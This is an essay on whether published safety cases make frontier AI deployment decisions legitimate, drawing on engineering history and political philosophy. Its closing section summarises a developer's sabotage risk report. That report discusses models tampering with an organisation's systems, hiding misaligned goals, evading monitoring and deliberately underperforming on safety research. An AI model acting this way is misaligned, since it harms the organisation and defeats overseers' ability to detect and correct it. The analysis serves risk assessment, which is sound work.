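# Do Published Safety Cases Make AI Deployment Decisions Legitimate?

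## What a safety case is and what legitimacy means

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. For decades, British engineers have written safety cases for nuclear plants, oil platforms, railways and military aircraft. Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, are now adopting the method. Anthropic and Google DeepMind provide for safety cases in their policies on severe risks, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a critique from the University of York.

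A developer writes such an argument to support a deployment decision, meaning a decision to put a model into use either inside the company (internal deployment) or with customers and the public (external deployment). A sound argument gives a reason to think that the risk is small. It does not show that the company was the right body to accept that risk on behalf of everyone exposed to it, or that those people will agree that it was.

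### The parts of a safety case

A safety case has a single top claim, for instance that the chance of a public model helping someone carry out a mass-casualty attack is below a stated figure. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) stress in *Safety cases for frontier AI* that this claim must be about an outcome. A developer who shows only that it followed a standard, or ran the best available tests, has not yet shown that the system is safe enough. The top claim must also define "safe enough". In their sample case, a risk is unacceptable if the model has a yearly chance of 1 in 10 million or more of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people.

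The top claim is supported by sub-claims that together must imply it. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments available to AI developers into four types. A developer can argue that the model is incapable of causing a catastrophe (inability), that safeguards would prevent one (control), that the model behaves well even though it could do harm (trustworthiness) or, for far more powerful systems, that credible AI advisers judge it safe (deference).

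Even an inability argument, the simplest of these, needs a good deal of support. A red team, a group of people who play the part of attackers, lists ways that users or the model itself could cause the catastrophe. The team then designs proxy tasks that any model able to carry out those plans could also do. If the model still fails these tasks after being trained on them, the developer also has to show that the training would have brought out a hidden ability, that the model will not gain the ability while in use, and that the red team was about as inventive as real attackers. Clymer and colleagues expect trouble with the last claim, because users may combine the model with other software in ways that no red team tried.

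Evidence supports the lowest sub-claims. It can be test results, expert judgements or records of procedures, and the developer has to explain why each item is relevant to its claim. Feakins and colleagues fault one AI template for basing the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks directly on evidence, with no reasoning to connect the two.

Finally, the developer states the setting and the assumptions under which the argument holds. In the sample by Buhl and colleagues, anyone with a free account can use the model, and an automated monitor flags suspected violations to staff. The sample allows for a year of improvement in prompting and surrounding software, and for a set amount of extra training. The developer must write a new safety case for anything beyond those limits. Readers are supposed to presume that the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise.

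### System cards, risk reports and safety frameworks

Journalists and even specialists confuse safety cases with several other documents that developers publish. The most common is the system card, which developers release with a model to describe its test results and safeguards. Developers also use system cards to record a model's intended uses and limitations, though Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues found this practice uneven in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). A system card can contain all the evidence for a safety case but lack the argument. Buhl and colleagues think existing cards arguably already make inability arguments, but only implicitly, so readers have to supply the missing steps.

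A safety framework is a company-wide policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities the company will test for and what it will do if it finds them. It covers every frontier model the company builds, whereas a safety case covers one system in one setting. OpenAI (2026) describes its Preparedness Framework as the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks, and has added a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices line up with new laws in California and the European Union. To make a safety case from a model's compliance with the company's framework, the developer would also have to justify the framework itself by explaining why a model that stays under its thresholds is safe enough.

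A risk report is a developer's published assessment of the risks from its models, and it may contain a safety case. Anthropic, for example, promises to describe in its Risk Reports how it checks training data against the document that sets out its model's intended values. Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* (2025), by Ryan Greenblatt, argues that companies should publish risk reports rather than safety cases. Such a report would gather the strongest evidence for and against risk, including incidents and broken commitments, and would not have to conclude that the risk is any particular size. Greenblatt thinks that asking researchers to argue for safety would distort their judgement, especially because the company would very likely go ahead even if they failed.

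Evidence about these risks is thin, and the companies control much of the search for it, so it matters who has the burden of proof. A lack of evidence is a reason to pause if the company must show that its system is safe, but a reason to carry on if others must show that it is dangerous. Greenblatt accepts that the burden belongs with developers, but expects that a demand for safety cases would mostly produce bad ones, which is the main objection to requiring them. Greenblatt would still let a developer put a safety case inside the risk report, where outsiders could criticise it, so the disagreement with those who want safety cases is smaller than it looks.

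### From nuclear licensing to frontier AI

According to Feakins and colleagues, Britain formally introduced the safety case for its nuclear industry in 1965. Nuclear licensing is slightly older, since the *Nuclear Installations Act 1965* consolidated earlier Acts, the first from 1959. A condition of site licences under that Act, set out in guidance from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), now requires the operator to produce an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety.

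*Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) reviewed the use of safety cases in six British industries. Accidents such as the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform drove much of their spread. Regulators moved from prescribing designs to setting goals, which operators then had to show they had met. Operators usually kept their safety cases confidential. They wrote them for a regulator that could withhold permission to operate, and hardly at all for the public.

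Clymer and colleagues brought the idea to frontier AI in March 2024, and Buhl and colleagues developed it that October. Both teams pointed to the record of safety cases in older industries. Feakins and colleagues object that the AI versions omit much of what made the originals useful. Aerospace engineers consider an aircraft safe because of decisions they made throughout its design, with test flights as additional evidence, whereas the AI work concentrates on tests at release. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, acknowledged in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?* that nobody yet knew how to write a full and correct safety case for a frontier system.

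Safety cases also lost their regulator when they were adapted for AI. Buhl and colleagues describe three steps: a developer writes the safety case, a reviewer examines it, and a decision-maker acts on it. In the nuclear industry, the regulator must approve the case before it grants a licence. In the self-regulated version for AI, one team inside the company writes the case, another reviews it, and the company's leaders decide.

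### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer wants to offer a model to the public and worries about one kind of misuse, an attack that would kill about 1,000 people. It expects 100 serious attempts a year. It argues that 1% of them get past the safeguards, and that 1 in 10,000 of those then succeeds because of the model's help. The yearly risk is

100 × 0.01 × 0.0001 = 0.0001,

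or 1 in 10,000. (Strictly, this is the expected number of successful attacks in a year. At values this small it is practically the same as the chance of at least one.)

All three inputs are factual estimates. Records of banned accounts help estimate the number of attempts, red-team exercises help estimate the share that gets through, and experiments with and without the model help estimate how much its help matters. Each estimate could be wrong, and a good reviewer would know which assumptions to question. For example, if the safeguards stop mainly clumsy attackers, the 1% who get through are the most capable, and a success rate measured on average attackers is too low for them. If their true rate is 1 in 1,000, the yearly risk is also 1 in 1,000, ten times the published figure.

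Even if everyone agrees on all three inputs, the developer still has to assume that 1 in 10,000 is low enough, and no test of the model can establish that. Clymer and colleagues mention 0.1% as an example of an acceptable chance of catastrophe over the period for which a developer seeks approval. If that period is a year, the invented model passes, because its risk is a tenth of that limit. It fails under the sample threshold of Buhl and colleagues, 1 in 10 million a year, because its risk is a thousand times higher. The two thresholds differ by a factor of 10,000, though neither team offers its figure as the correct one.

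Closing that gap requires a judgement about values. The invented risk averages one death every ten years, but the deaths would come a thousand at a time, and people may reasonably find that worse than the same number of deaths spread across separate accidents. They may also care who gains from the model and who would die. Ziosi and colleagues explain that standard risk management separates risk analysis, which estimates how likely and how severe a harm is, from risk evaluation, which decides whether that risk is acceptable. According to Sujan and colleagues, Britain's national safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, tied its published criteria to society's changing preferences, values and expectations.

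Questions of fact and questions of value are not fully separate. The developer in the example chose to count attacks that kill a thousand people, and to leave out harms such as psychological harm to users, before estimating anything. In discussing the AI literature, Feakins and colleagues ask who decides which hazards count, and they say that regulators, users and developers all have a part in deciding how much risk to tolerate. Buhl and colleagues note that regulators typically set the objectives of a safety case where there is regulation, though developers can also select them.

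### Legitimacy, safety, legality and trust

Whoever sets the acceptable risk level for a public model also sets it for people who never use the model and never agreed to the risk, so it is reasonable to ask whether the decision was legitimate. Legitimacy has two senses. A decision is normatively legitimate if someone entitled to make it does so in a way that those affected have reason to accept. Philosophers disagree about where that entitlement comes from and how far giving reasons can help create it. Perceived legitimacy is the belief that a decision was rightly made, which researchers can measure with surveys and experiments.

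Perceived legitimacy can easily differ from actual legitimacy. For example, a developer might hide an alarming test result and launch a model that people love. If most people surveyed then say the company decided properly, perceived legitimacy is high, but their approval depends on not knowing something that would have given them reason to object.

Neither kind of legitimacy guarantees that a system is safe. On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, recalled in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017) that the original manufacturers had spent four years on it and that officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session. About 40% of the risks were still open or poorly controlled, including the one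 that destroyed the aircraft. The aircraft was dangerous even though the people in charge accepted the decision to keep flying it. Few of the people who flew and maintained the aircraft knew that the safety case existed.

A decision can be normatively legitimate or safe without being both. A parliament may permit a technology after openly debating a small risk of an accident, and the accident may then happen. Or a company may release a model on a hunch, without consulting anyone, and avoid harm only by luck.

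Legality depends on the law in force. In a country with no statute on AI releases, a company can lawfully expose residents to a serious risk without telling them, and the residents could reasonably say that the choice was not the company's to make. Public opinion can also differ from the law. People might applaud a company for releasing a useful medical model before filing a compulsory notification.

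Trust is an expectation about how a person or organisation will behave, and it usually extends over many decisions. A customer may trust a developer's engineers completely and still believe that parliament should have set the risk level. Conversely, voters regularly accept the authority of governments they distrust. Trust also does not confer normative legitimacy, because a company may earn trust by making reliable products and then refuse to give any reasons for a dangerous release.

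A good safety case has traditionally been evidence that its writers understood their system, which gave readers one sound reason for trust. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues warn in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) that this evidence is weakening, because developers work under time pressure and AI tools can now produce a coherent-looking safety case that no human has properly understood. They propose that decision-makers state what they do and do not understand, in a form that others can test. They have drafted such tests but not yet tried them on anyone.

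Entitlement to decide is harder to test. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) reports that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee supposedly has the power to halt a model's release. Such a rule determines who may decide within the company, but not what entitles the company to decide for everyone else.

Evaluating published safety cases therefore requires evidence on three separate questions: whether the model is safe enough, who was entitled to decide that and set the acceptable level of risk, and whether the people affected accept the decision.

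## When giving reasons makes a decision legitimate

Political philosophers have long asked what could entitle some people to exercise power over others, and reasons play a large part in most of their answers. A ruler who can explain a decision to the people it affects seems to have a better claim to authority over them than one who cannot. Developers who publish safety cases also offer reasons, and they would benefit if good public reasons were enough to make a deployment decision legitimate. Some philosophers come close to that view, while others think a decision-maker also needs a separate right to decide.

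### The publicity requirement

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, the philosopher Lazar begins with power, the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they cannot do the same in return. Lazar's examples are mostly algorithms that sort people, such as the software American courts consult when deciding whom to detain before trial. Releasing a model is a different kind of act, but it fits the definition because a company that exposes strangers to a new danger changes their prospects, and they have no comparable power over the company.

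According to Lazar, people who hold power must use it for good ends and in the right way, and they must have proper authority. Using it in the right way means staying within limits, following rules that others can know in advance, treating like cases alike, and answering to people who can challenge a decision and eventually replace whoever made it. Proper authority is the standing to make a decision for other people, which is different from making the right decision. Lazar thinks it comes from being authorised by those people, usually through democratic institutions. Good ends can make up for failing to meet the other two requirements only when something of overwhelming moral importance is at stake.

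Lazar derives the publicity requirement from these demands, which is that people subject to a power must be able to find out whether its holders are using it rightly. A state could do only good things while its citizens had no way to discover whether officials kept to the rules or had any right to their posts. Nobody could hold those officials to account, because nobody can challenge a breach they cannot detect. The citizens would also lose their standing as the officials' equals. Citizens ordinarily make up for an official's power over them by setting limits on it, but these citizens would not know whether the limits held.

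Authorisation needs to be public for much the same reasons as consent. Consent means little if people do not know what they are agreeing to, and they cannot withdraw it from something they do not know is happening. Third parties also need to know what has been agreed. In one of Lazar's examples, a town uses a computer to pick 1,000 litter constables in secret and keeps no record of the choice. The next day, a stranger orders you to pick up some rubbish. The stranger may be a constable but cannot prove it. Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give its constables any authority.

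The appeal to equality is the weakest part of the argument. Lazar claims that if you cannot tell whether others are treating you as an equal, then they are not. One could reply that an official who treats someone fairly in secret has still treated them fairly. But the argument from accountability does not depend on that claim and is enough on its own to support the requirement.

To meet this requirement, officials only have to be able to explain themselves if asked, in a way that a reasonably competent citizen could follow. They do not have to explain every decision to every citizen, and they can often explain a whole system of decisions at once. Juries, for example, deliberate in private, but anyone can learn how courts select jurors, what evidence jurors may hear and how a defendant can appeal. Lazar also accepts that some explanations should go to the public's representatives rather than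 to the public.

The content of the explanation matters more for developers. Lazar asks which rule the decision-maker applied, on what evidence, and whether a small change in the assumptions would have reversed the result, because people have a claim to protection from decisions that are right only by luck. Lazar also asks for an audit trail showing who made the decision, who authorised them, and so on back to the people as a whole. The developer in the invented example would therefore need to publish its yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 and also explain which assumption could make the risk ten times higher, who chose the acceptable-risk level, and what entitled them to choose it for everyone else.

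Public reasons are therefore necessary but not sufficient on Lazar's account. Lazar distinguishes an explanation of a decision, which covers how and why someone made it, from a "mere justification", which shows only that the decision was good. Most of a safety case is justification in this sense. It may be sound and still leave out how the company reached its decision and by what right. Adding those facts would satisfy the publicity requirement, but it would not give the company any authority it lacked. If the invented developer published everything, including the fact that no public body ever considered the risk, readers could see that the company did not have proper authority.

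Critics of explanation often reply that accuracy matters more, since a sensible patient would choose a treatment that works for unknown reasons over a worse one that doctors understand. Lazar answers that medicine has three advantages that most exercises of power lack: researchers can test treatments in trials, patients have good grounds to trust their doctors, and doctors want roughly what their patients want. A developer's estimate of a rare catastrophe does badly on the first and the last. Nobody can run a trial of a 1-in-10,000 disaster. Five years without an attack would hardly help anyone tell a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 from one of 1 in 1,000, because the chance of such a record is about 99.95% in the first case and about 99.5% in the second. The developer's interests also differ from the public's, because it earns money from the release while strangers bear part of the danger.

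### Reasons that everyone could accept

John Rawls, the American political philosopher, gave reasons a larger role. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he started from the fact that free people will always disagree about religion and morality, yet live under laws that the state enforces on all of them. Rawls thought that this power is legitimate if officials exercise it under a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens could endorse. He also thought that on fundamental questions officials should rely on reasons that do not presuppose any one faith or philosophy. Philosophers call this public justification, meaning that those affected by a decision receive reasons they can examine and could accept, so citizens who lose an argument have not simply had to give in to stronger people.

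Rawls developed this idea for constitutions, but it can be applied fairly easily to AI deployment. A developer would have to defend its risk estimates with methods that anyone could check, and the level of risk it considers acceptable with values that nearly everyone shares, such as an interest in staying alive and in getting a fair share of any benefits. Wanting to launch before a competitor would not justify that level, because it gives the people at risk no reason to accept the danger.

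This would rule out some bad arguments for release, but it would not settle how low the risk has to be. Reasonable people could defend either the limit the invented model passes or the far stricter one it fails. Both sides could appeal to shared values, so somebody still has to choose. Rawls could leave such choices to the institutions that a constitution sets up, but a developer that makes the choice itself has no such institution behind it.

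Another difficulty is that "could accept" refers to hypothetical people. The political theorist Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, points out that no justification would persuade everyone in an actual public. Theorists in this tradition therefore ask what citizens would agree to if they were better informed and better motivated than real ones. Pamuk objects that this leaves real citizens with nothing to do except receive the result. The problem is worse when a company applies this test, because it could conclude, without asking anyone, that reasonable people would accept its decision.

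### Accountability for reasonableness

In the late 1990s, the philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin developed a more practical theory, with decisions such as an American health insurer's refusal to pay for a new treatment in mind. Many of these insurers were private companies that nobody had elected, and a patient whose claim they refused could fairly ask what gave them the right. The subtitle of Daniels's editorial *Accountability for reasonableness* (2000) gives the main idea, that establishing a fair process for setting priorities is easier than agreeing on principles.

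*Accountability for reasonableness* (Daniels and Sabin, 2008) describes a fair process as one that meets four conditions. Decision-makers must be fully open about the grounds for their decisions (publicity). They must rely on reasons that those with a stake can agree are relevant (relevance), and they must be willing to revise a decision when new evidence or arguments appear (appeal and revision). Somebody must also make sure that they do all this (enforcement). *Priority setting in developing countries health care institutions*, a study of a Ugandan hospital, adds that the people who must be able to agree on relevance are "fair-minded" ones, who look for terms of cooperation they can justify to one another, and that enforcement can be voluntary or public.

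Such a process can still reach a wrong decision. *From General Principles to Procedural Values*, a 2021 article on digital health ethics, compares it to a fair trial, where people can accept a "not guilty" verdict even if they think the defendant did it. Patients might likewise accept that an insurer had the right to refuse a treatment they believe it should have covered.

The theory does not require a vote or a public consultation. Hutton Ferris and Kniess (2026), in *Should We Use Citizens' Assemblies to Make Health Policy?*, conclude that participation is neither necessary nor sufficient for legitimacy under the theory. Daniels thought that lay members of a panel could raise reasons that others had missed, but that they could not make its decisions legitimate by representing the public, because no constituency had elected them or could recall them. A private body could therefore meet all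 four conditions without a democratic mandate. No other major theory comes as close to holding that a company can make its decisions legitimate by explaining them properly. Daniels and Sabin list health systems in Canada, Britain, New Zealand and Sweden that have explicitly applied the framework, along with parts of the American system such as Kaiser Permanente, a private health plan.

The hypothetical developer could largely meet Daniels and Sabin's conditions. It would publish the 1-in-10,000 estimate, the assumptions behind it and its reasons for accepting that level of risk, and explain what benefits it expected and for whom. If an outside researcher then showed that capable attackers succeed ten times as often as the developer had assumed, the developer would have to reconsider the release, and someone with the power to stop the release would make sure it did. People who preferred a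 stricter limit might still think the decision wrong, but they would have much less reason to call it arbitrary.

Critics have focused on the relevance condition. *The ethical canary*, a 2024 article on priority setting in healthcare, reports complaints that the condition is indeterminate, and adds that people disagree about fair procedures as well as fair outcomes. Badano (2017), in *If You're a Rawlsian, How Come You're So Close to Utilitarianism*, argues that the framework leaves conflicts between values to intuition, which lets in custom and vested interests. In AI, for example, a developer might argue that it should release a risky model because a competitor will soon release a similar one anyway. Fair-minded people could disagree about whether that reason is relevant, and the developer would have a strong interest in the answer.

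The framework also suits insurers better than developers. An insurer with a limited budget has to refuse some treatments, so the only question is how it should choose. Nothing similar forces a developer to release a model this year. Insurers also spend money their members have paid in, which gives them at least some mandate to decide how to divide it. People who have no dealings with an AI company have given it no such mandate. Daniels and Sabin explain well how a body should make a decision it already has the authority to make, but their conditions do less to show that it has that authority. Voluntary enforcement makes this problem worse, since a developer that polices itself could claim to have met every condition.

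### Being right and being in charge

In *Justification and Legitimacy*, Simmons (1999) argues that having a good justification is separate from having a right to decide. We justify a state by answering objections to it, for instance by showing that it is morally acceptable and that life under it is better than life without any state. Legitimacy, in Simmons's sense, is the state's right to impose duties on particular people and enforce them, which is a strong form of proper authority. Following John Locke, Simmons holds that this right depends on the actual history between the state and each subject, above all whether that person freely consented.

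Simmons illustrates the difference with a business. A firm can be efficient, generous and useful, and treat its willing clients perfectly, without gaining any right to have you as a client. It also cannot do you an unrequested favour and then start giving you orders. Even a convincing safety case for the invented model would answer objections about the danger without establishing any relationship between the developer and a person who has never dealt with it.

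Public approval would not make a deployment decision legitimate. Many social scientists follow Max Weber in treating a government as legitimate to the extent that its subjects believe it is. Simmons objects that a state could then become more legitimate by indoctrinating its subjects, or just because they are stupid, and the same objection applies to companies.

David Estlund makes a related point in *Democratic Authority* (2008). Estlund accepts that some people know better than others what ought to be done, but denies that this gives them authority over others. A doctor may know what you should eat without having the right to make you eat it. Estlund also argues that reasonable people disagree about who the political experts are, and that nobody should have to obey an expert whose claim to rule they could reasonably reject. The staff of an AI company may well know more than anyone else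 about how often attackers get past its safeguards, but that knowledge alone does not entitle them to decide how much danger the rest of the population should live with.

Joseph Raz replies that expertise can sometimes ground authority. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he treats authority as a kind of service. One person normally has authority over another if the second would act better on the reasons that already apply to them by following the first person's instructions than by working things out alone. A pharmacist who tells you not to combine two drugs has this kind of authority, because you want to avoid being poisoned and the pharmacist knows more about how to do so. Himma (2007) objects, in *Just 'Cause You're Smarter than Me Doesn't Give You a Right*, that knowing more than someone does not give you authority over them. Raz later partly answered this objection by adding that authority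 extends only to matters where getting the right answer is more important than deciding for oneself.

Raz's argument helps developers mainly with questions of fact. A government that wants to know how many serious attacks to expect might do better to rely on the company's records than on its own guesses. Even then, officials would need evidence that the company predicts well and reports honestly, since it has commercial reasons to report a low number. The argument gives the company very little support on whether 1 in 10,000 is acceptable. Knowing how a model works gives nobody special insight into how much risk other people should bear for its benefits, and people have good reason to want to decide that kind of question for themselves. Raz was also writing about instructions, and the developer gives the possible victims of an attack no instructions that they could do better by following.

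But that last observation also weakens the case against the developer. Simmons is writing about the right to impose duties and use force, and a company that releases a model does neither. It needs only permission to expose people to a risk. Simmons concedes that if legitimacy means only permission, the gap between justification and legitimacy is much smaller. Drivers put pedestrians at risk every day without asking them, and most people think the benefits of cars justify this. If every pedestrian had a veto, nobody could drive. Consent is a very demanding test even for governments, since hardly anyone chose the state they live under.

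Individual consent therefore cannot be a condition for every risky decision. But legislatures, not drivers, set speed limits and the rules on licences and insurance, and pedestrians help elect those legislatures. Lazar's authorisation fits this arrangement better than Locke's consent. It requires that someone accountable to the people affected has agreed to the acceptable level of risk, but the developer need not ask each person.

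Simmons also discusses a Kantian view on which a good enough justification does confer authority. Immanuel Kant thought that nobody's rights are secure without a common system of law, so everyone has a duty to join one, whether or not they have consented. Simmons objects that this does not explain why people must obey the particular state that claims authority over them. Even if Kant was right, his argument applies only to institutions without which nobody's rights would be secure, and nobody could plausibly claim that secure rights depend on the release of a commercial model.

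### Explanations that only experts can use

Even a developer with proper authority would have to give explanations that people can use, and Pamuk doubts that disclosure alone provides them. When a government publishes technical details of an algorithm, citizens get parameters and calculations they cannot follow, with no explanation of what they mean. They then depend on experts to select and translate the information. Those experts often work for the companies that build the systems and have interests of their own. Pamuk thinks disclosure is still better than secrecy, but that it creates a new group of powerful experts whom citizens cannot easily hold to account.

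One of Pamuk's examples is a tool that Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses to screen reports of child abuse and neglect. The tool gives each child a risk score, which staff consult when deciding whether to send an investigator. The county published much of its data and methods, commissioned two outside evaluations and an ethics study, and let a researcher watch the staff at work. The tool's designers reported that it had reduced racial bias, but other researchers found that its predictions were biased and that staff had lessened the effect by distrusting them. According to Pamuk, this dispute stayed among academics, and no county official ever defended the choices behind the tool in a forum that the affected families could reach.

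The same could easily happen with a long safety case. Specialists would argue about whether 1% of attackers really get past the safeguards. Everyone else would have to choose which specialists to believe, and might never learn that the company had also decided how many deaths to risk.

Pamuk's remedy is a "system-level justification", in which those responsible explain what the system is for, what they designed it to achieve, which trade-offs they made and who gains or loses. People can judge most of this without technical knowledge. In 2020 the British government cancelled school-leaving exams because of the pandemic and used an algorithm to assign grades. Almost 40% of students got lower grades than they had expected, and good students at large state schools suffered most. The government explained that it had wanted to limit grade inflation and keep grades in line with past averages. The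 public could then see how those aims had led to the unfair results. Protests followed, and the head of the exams regulator and the most senior civil servant in the education department both resigned.

Pamuk also uses the case against Lazar. The education secretary had authorised the algorithm, it followed consistent rules, and it broke no discrimination law. It met Lazar's procedural standards, yet people had good reason to reject it. This shows that correct procedure is not enough, but Lazar also requires good ends and wants officials to put their value judgements on record so that citizens can object to them. Pamuk and Lazar agree more about what a developer should publish than Pamuk suggests.

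A system-level justification for the invented model would be short. The developer would state what probability of a mass killing it is willing to accept, what it expects others to gain in return, and why it did not set a stricter limit. People without technical expertise could dispute that justification.

The government could withdraw the exam grades, and did so within days, but it could not undo a catastrophe. Pamuk describes accountability as happening after a decision, and notes that full democratic control would also need public involvement at the design stage. If a mistake could kill a thousand people, a chance to object afterwards is worth very little, so the explanation and the challenge both have to come before the release.

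### Customers and bystanders

A developer might reply that none of this applies to a company that sells a product and does not tax anyone, make laws or put people in prison. Nobody asks a bakery to show that the public authorised it to sell bread. The bakery obeys food safety laws, and customers who dislike it can go elsewhere.

Lazar answers this objection by separating three ways in which a community can authorise power. Public authorities act in the community's name. Some private companies act on its behalf, doing work that a public authority might have done, as when online platforms enforce copyright. Most companies act only by its leave, so the community tolerates their power but is not represented by them. Lazar holds companies that act on the community's behalf to nearly the same standards as governments. A company that acts by leave must still be able to show that it has that leave,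 but the detailed standards of fair procedure may not apply to it. An AI developer selling access to a model seems to belong mostly in this last group, so under Lazar's theory it faces weaker requirements than a ministry does.

A company cannot get that permission from its customers alone. Lazar doubts that even customers give meaningful consent by clicking "accept" on terms and conditions, because consent requires a reasonable alternative. More importantly, customers have no authority to accept risks on behalf of other people. Most victims of the hypothetical attack would never have used the model and could not have opted out of the danger. The same problem arises with internal deployment, which involves no customers at all. If a model that a company uses only for its own research helped to cause a disaster, nobody outside the company could have avoided the risk by choosing a different product.

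The size of the risk complicates this answer. Suppose the attack would happen in a country of 60 million people, each equally likely to be a victim. Each resident's yearly chance of dying in it would be about 1 in 600 million. People impose larger risks on each other all the time, and no resident could complain much about this one on their own behalf. But the country as a whole could complain, because it faces a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of losing a thousand people at once. Lazar's theory can accommodate this complaint, because it treats explanations as owed primarily to the political community, and because small effects on many people can give a few people a great deal of power.

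Risks can also add up across companies. Jørgensen (2023), in *Just Governance and the Right to the Algorithmic City*, a reply to lectures by Lazar, suggests starting from the people who are subject to power and asking what they need to avoid oppression. Jørgensen argues that this brings out cases in which many separate actions restrict people even though nobody in particular is governing them. If ten developers each ran a separate yearly risk of 1 in 10,000, they would together create a yearly risk of about 1 in 1,000. None of them would have chosen that total or have to justify it in a safety case. From this point of view, it matters much less whether any one company counts as governing.

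The answer from bystanders has limits. If a product can harm only the adults who choose to use it, and they understand the risk and have real alternatives, their consent largely makes the company's decision legitimate, and the comparison with the bakery is fair. Some risks to strangers don't require a special procedure either. Airlines and chemical plants endanger people on the ground, but laws address those dangers. Where a legislature has considered a risk and set a limit, a company that stays within the limit has a good claim to be acting with proper authority as well as legally.

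The objection is much weaker where no law addresses the risk. Its defenders can appeal to the liberal principle that anything the law does not forbid is permitted. That principle works well for ordinary activities, partly because victims can sue for compensation afterwards. It is less convincing for a new danger that legislators have not yet examined and could cause more harm than any company could pay for. Legislators who have never discussed a risk have not agreed to it, and Jørgensen warns, in a different context, against treating silence as neutral.

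Risks that cross borders are a harder problem. Lazar derives authority from the political community in which someone exercises power, but a model released in one country can help an attacker in another. A legislature can authorise a risk for its own citizens, but it is unclear what would entitle it to do so for anyone else. Neither Lazar nor Daniels and Sabin resolve this.

### Conditions for a legitimate deployment decision

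Health researchers have already tried to turn this kind of theory into a practical test. *Does accountability for reasonableness work?*, a 2015 study protocol, describes an audit tool for judging how local health bodies in England make decisions, based on Daniels and Sabin's four conditions. A test for deployment decisions can borrow those conditions, but it has to add one about authority, since developers cannot assume that the decision is theirs. It should leave out public approval, for the reason Simmons gives. Lazar regards legitimacy as a matter of degree, so a decision can meet some conditions fully and others only in part. The list below applies to decisions that put people other than informed customers at serious risk. Defenders of the private-company view would dispute its final item wherever the law does not address the question.

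- The developer publishes its reasons for the decision, including the acceptable-risk level and why it chose that level, in terms that a competent non-specialist can follow.
- The people exposed to the risk could accept those reasons as relevant, whether or not they are customers.
- People who do not depend on the developer can check the evidence and tell the public what they find.
- Outsiders can challenge the decision while there is still time to change it, and the developer has to respond to what they show.
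- Somebody other than the developer can enforce these conditions.
- A body that answers to the people exposed, such as a legislature or a regulator acting under its laws, has set or approved the acceptable-risk level.

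## What developers have published and what they withhold

A developer that wants its deployment decision to be legitimate has to publish its reasons and say how much risk it accepts. Developers publish a great deal about their most capable models, but most of it is test results and descriptions of procedure. Full arguments that a model is safe enough are much rarer. One of the most complete is Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, a model the company released in February 2026.

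### The argument for Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic defines sabotage as a model using its access to an organisation's systems to tamper with them, or with the organisation's decisions, in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. The model might do this because it has dangerous goals or through an innocent mistake at a bad moment. Anthropic excludes attacks in which people deliberately use the model to do harm. It thinks much of the danger comes from its own use of Opus 4.6, because its staff rely on the model for research, model training and security, so a model with the goal of weakening the company's safeguards would often be working on them.

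Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, required an "affirmative case" for any model that could do the work of a junior researcher. According to *All the Lab's AI Safety Plans* (2025), a comparison of company policies, the case had to identify the main risks from models pursuing misaligned goals (ones their developers did not intend) and explain how the company had reduced them to acceptable levels. Anthropic found it difficult and subjective to judge whether Opus 4.6 had reached the junior-researcher threshold, so it wrote the report without settling the question. It had already practised on earlier models in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* in 2025. *Summary and Comments on Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk*, a favourable commentary, says that no developer had previously made anything like a safety case for a model.

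Anthropic makes four general claims in its argument about Opus 4.6. First, it says its training methods are unlikely to produce a model that consistently pursues dangerous goals. Second, people had used earlier Claude models widely, including for important work, without seeing signs of such goals, and Opus 4.6 resembles its predecessor, Opus 4.5. Third, Anthropic says its training tasks are too narrow to reward a model for seeking power. It had no precise definition of "narrow", so it gave Opus 4.5 the training code and asked it to score each task from 0 to 100 for incentives to seek power. No task scored above 18, but the scoring failed to run on a small minority. Fourth, Anthropic's researchers had tried to train misaligned models, and mostly got models that misbehaved inconsistently or readily confessed.

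Anthropic then claims that it looked for dangerous goals in the finished model and found none. It put the model in simulated scenarios, studied its internal workings, monitored early use and had outsiders test it. These checks would show little if the model could conceal its goals, so Anthropic also claims that Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to do that. It published some evidence against that claim. Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at carrying out a suspicious side task without attracting attention when told to do so. Anthropic called this concerning but did not think it undermined the conclusion.

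Anthropic's remaining claim is that if Opus 4.6 tried to do harm anyway, it would struggle to do anything ambitious without the company's monitoring catching it. Anthropic says the model has limited ability to reason without leaving readable traces or to carry out long, complicated plans.

These claims depend on each other. If Opus 4.6 could hide its goals, the clean test results would be much weaker evidence. The good record of earlier models would also be weaker evidence, because those models might have been hiding something too. Anthropic acknowledges that a model could in principle decide to do nothing suspicious for months, but thinks it very unlikely that models would reach that stage without earlier, clumsier failures exposing them. Anthropic is less sure it has ruled out models that generally behave well and become dangerous only in unusual situations, and it relies on its safeguards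 to contain them.

Anthropic next applies the claims to eight pathways by which sabotage could contribute to a catastrophe. For each pathway, it estimates how often the model would have to misbehave and how difficult the hardest actions would be. It then rates how much reassurance it gets from the model's lack of inclination to take those actions and from monitoring and similar safeguards.

| Pathway | What the model would have to do | Reassurance from lack of inclination | Reassurance from monitoring and safeguards |
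|---|---|---|---|
| Doing safety research slightly badly on purpose | Simple actions, very often | Strong | Weak |
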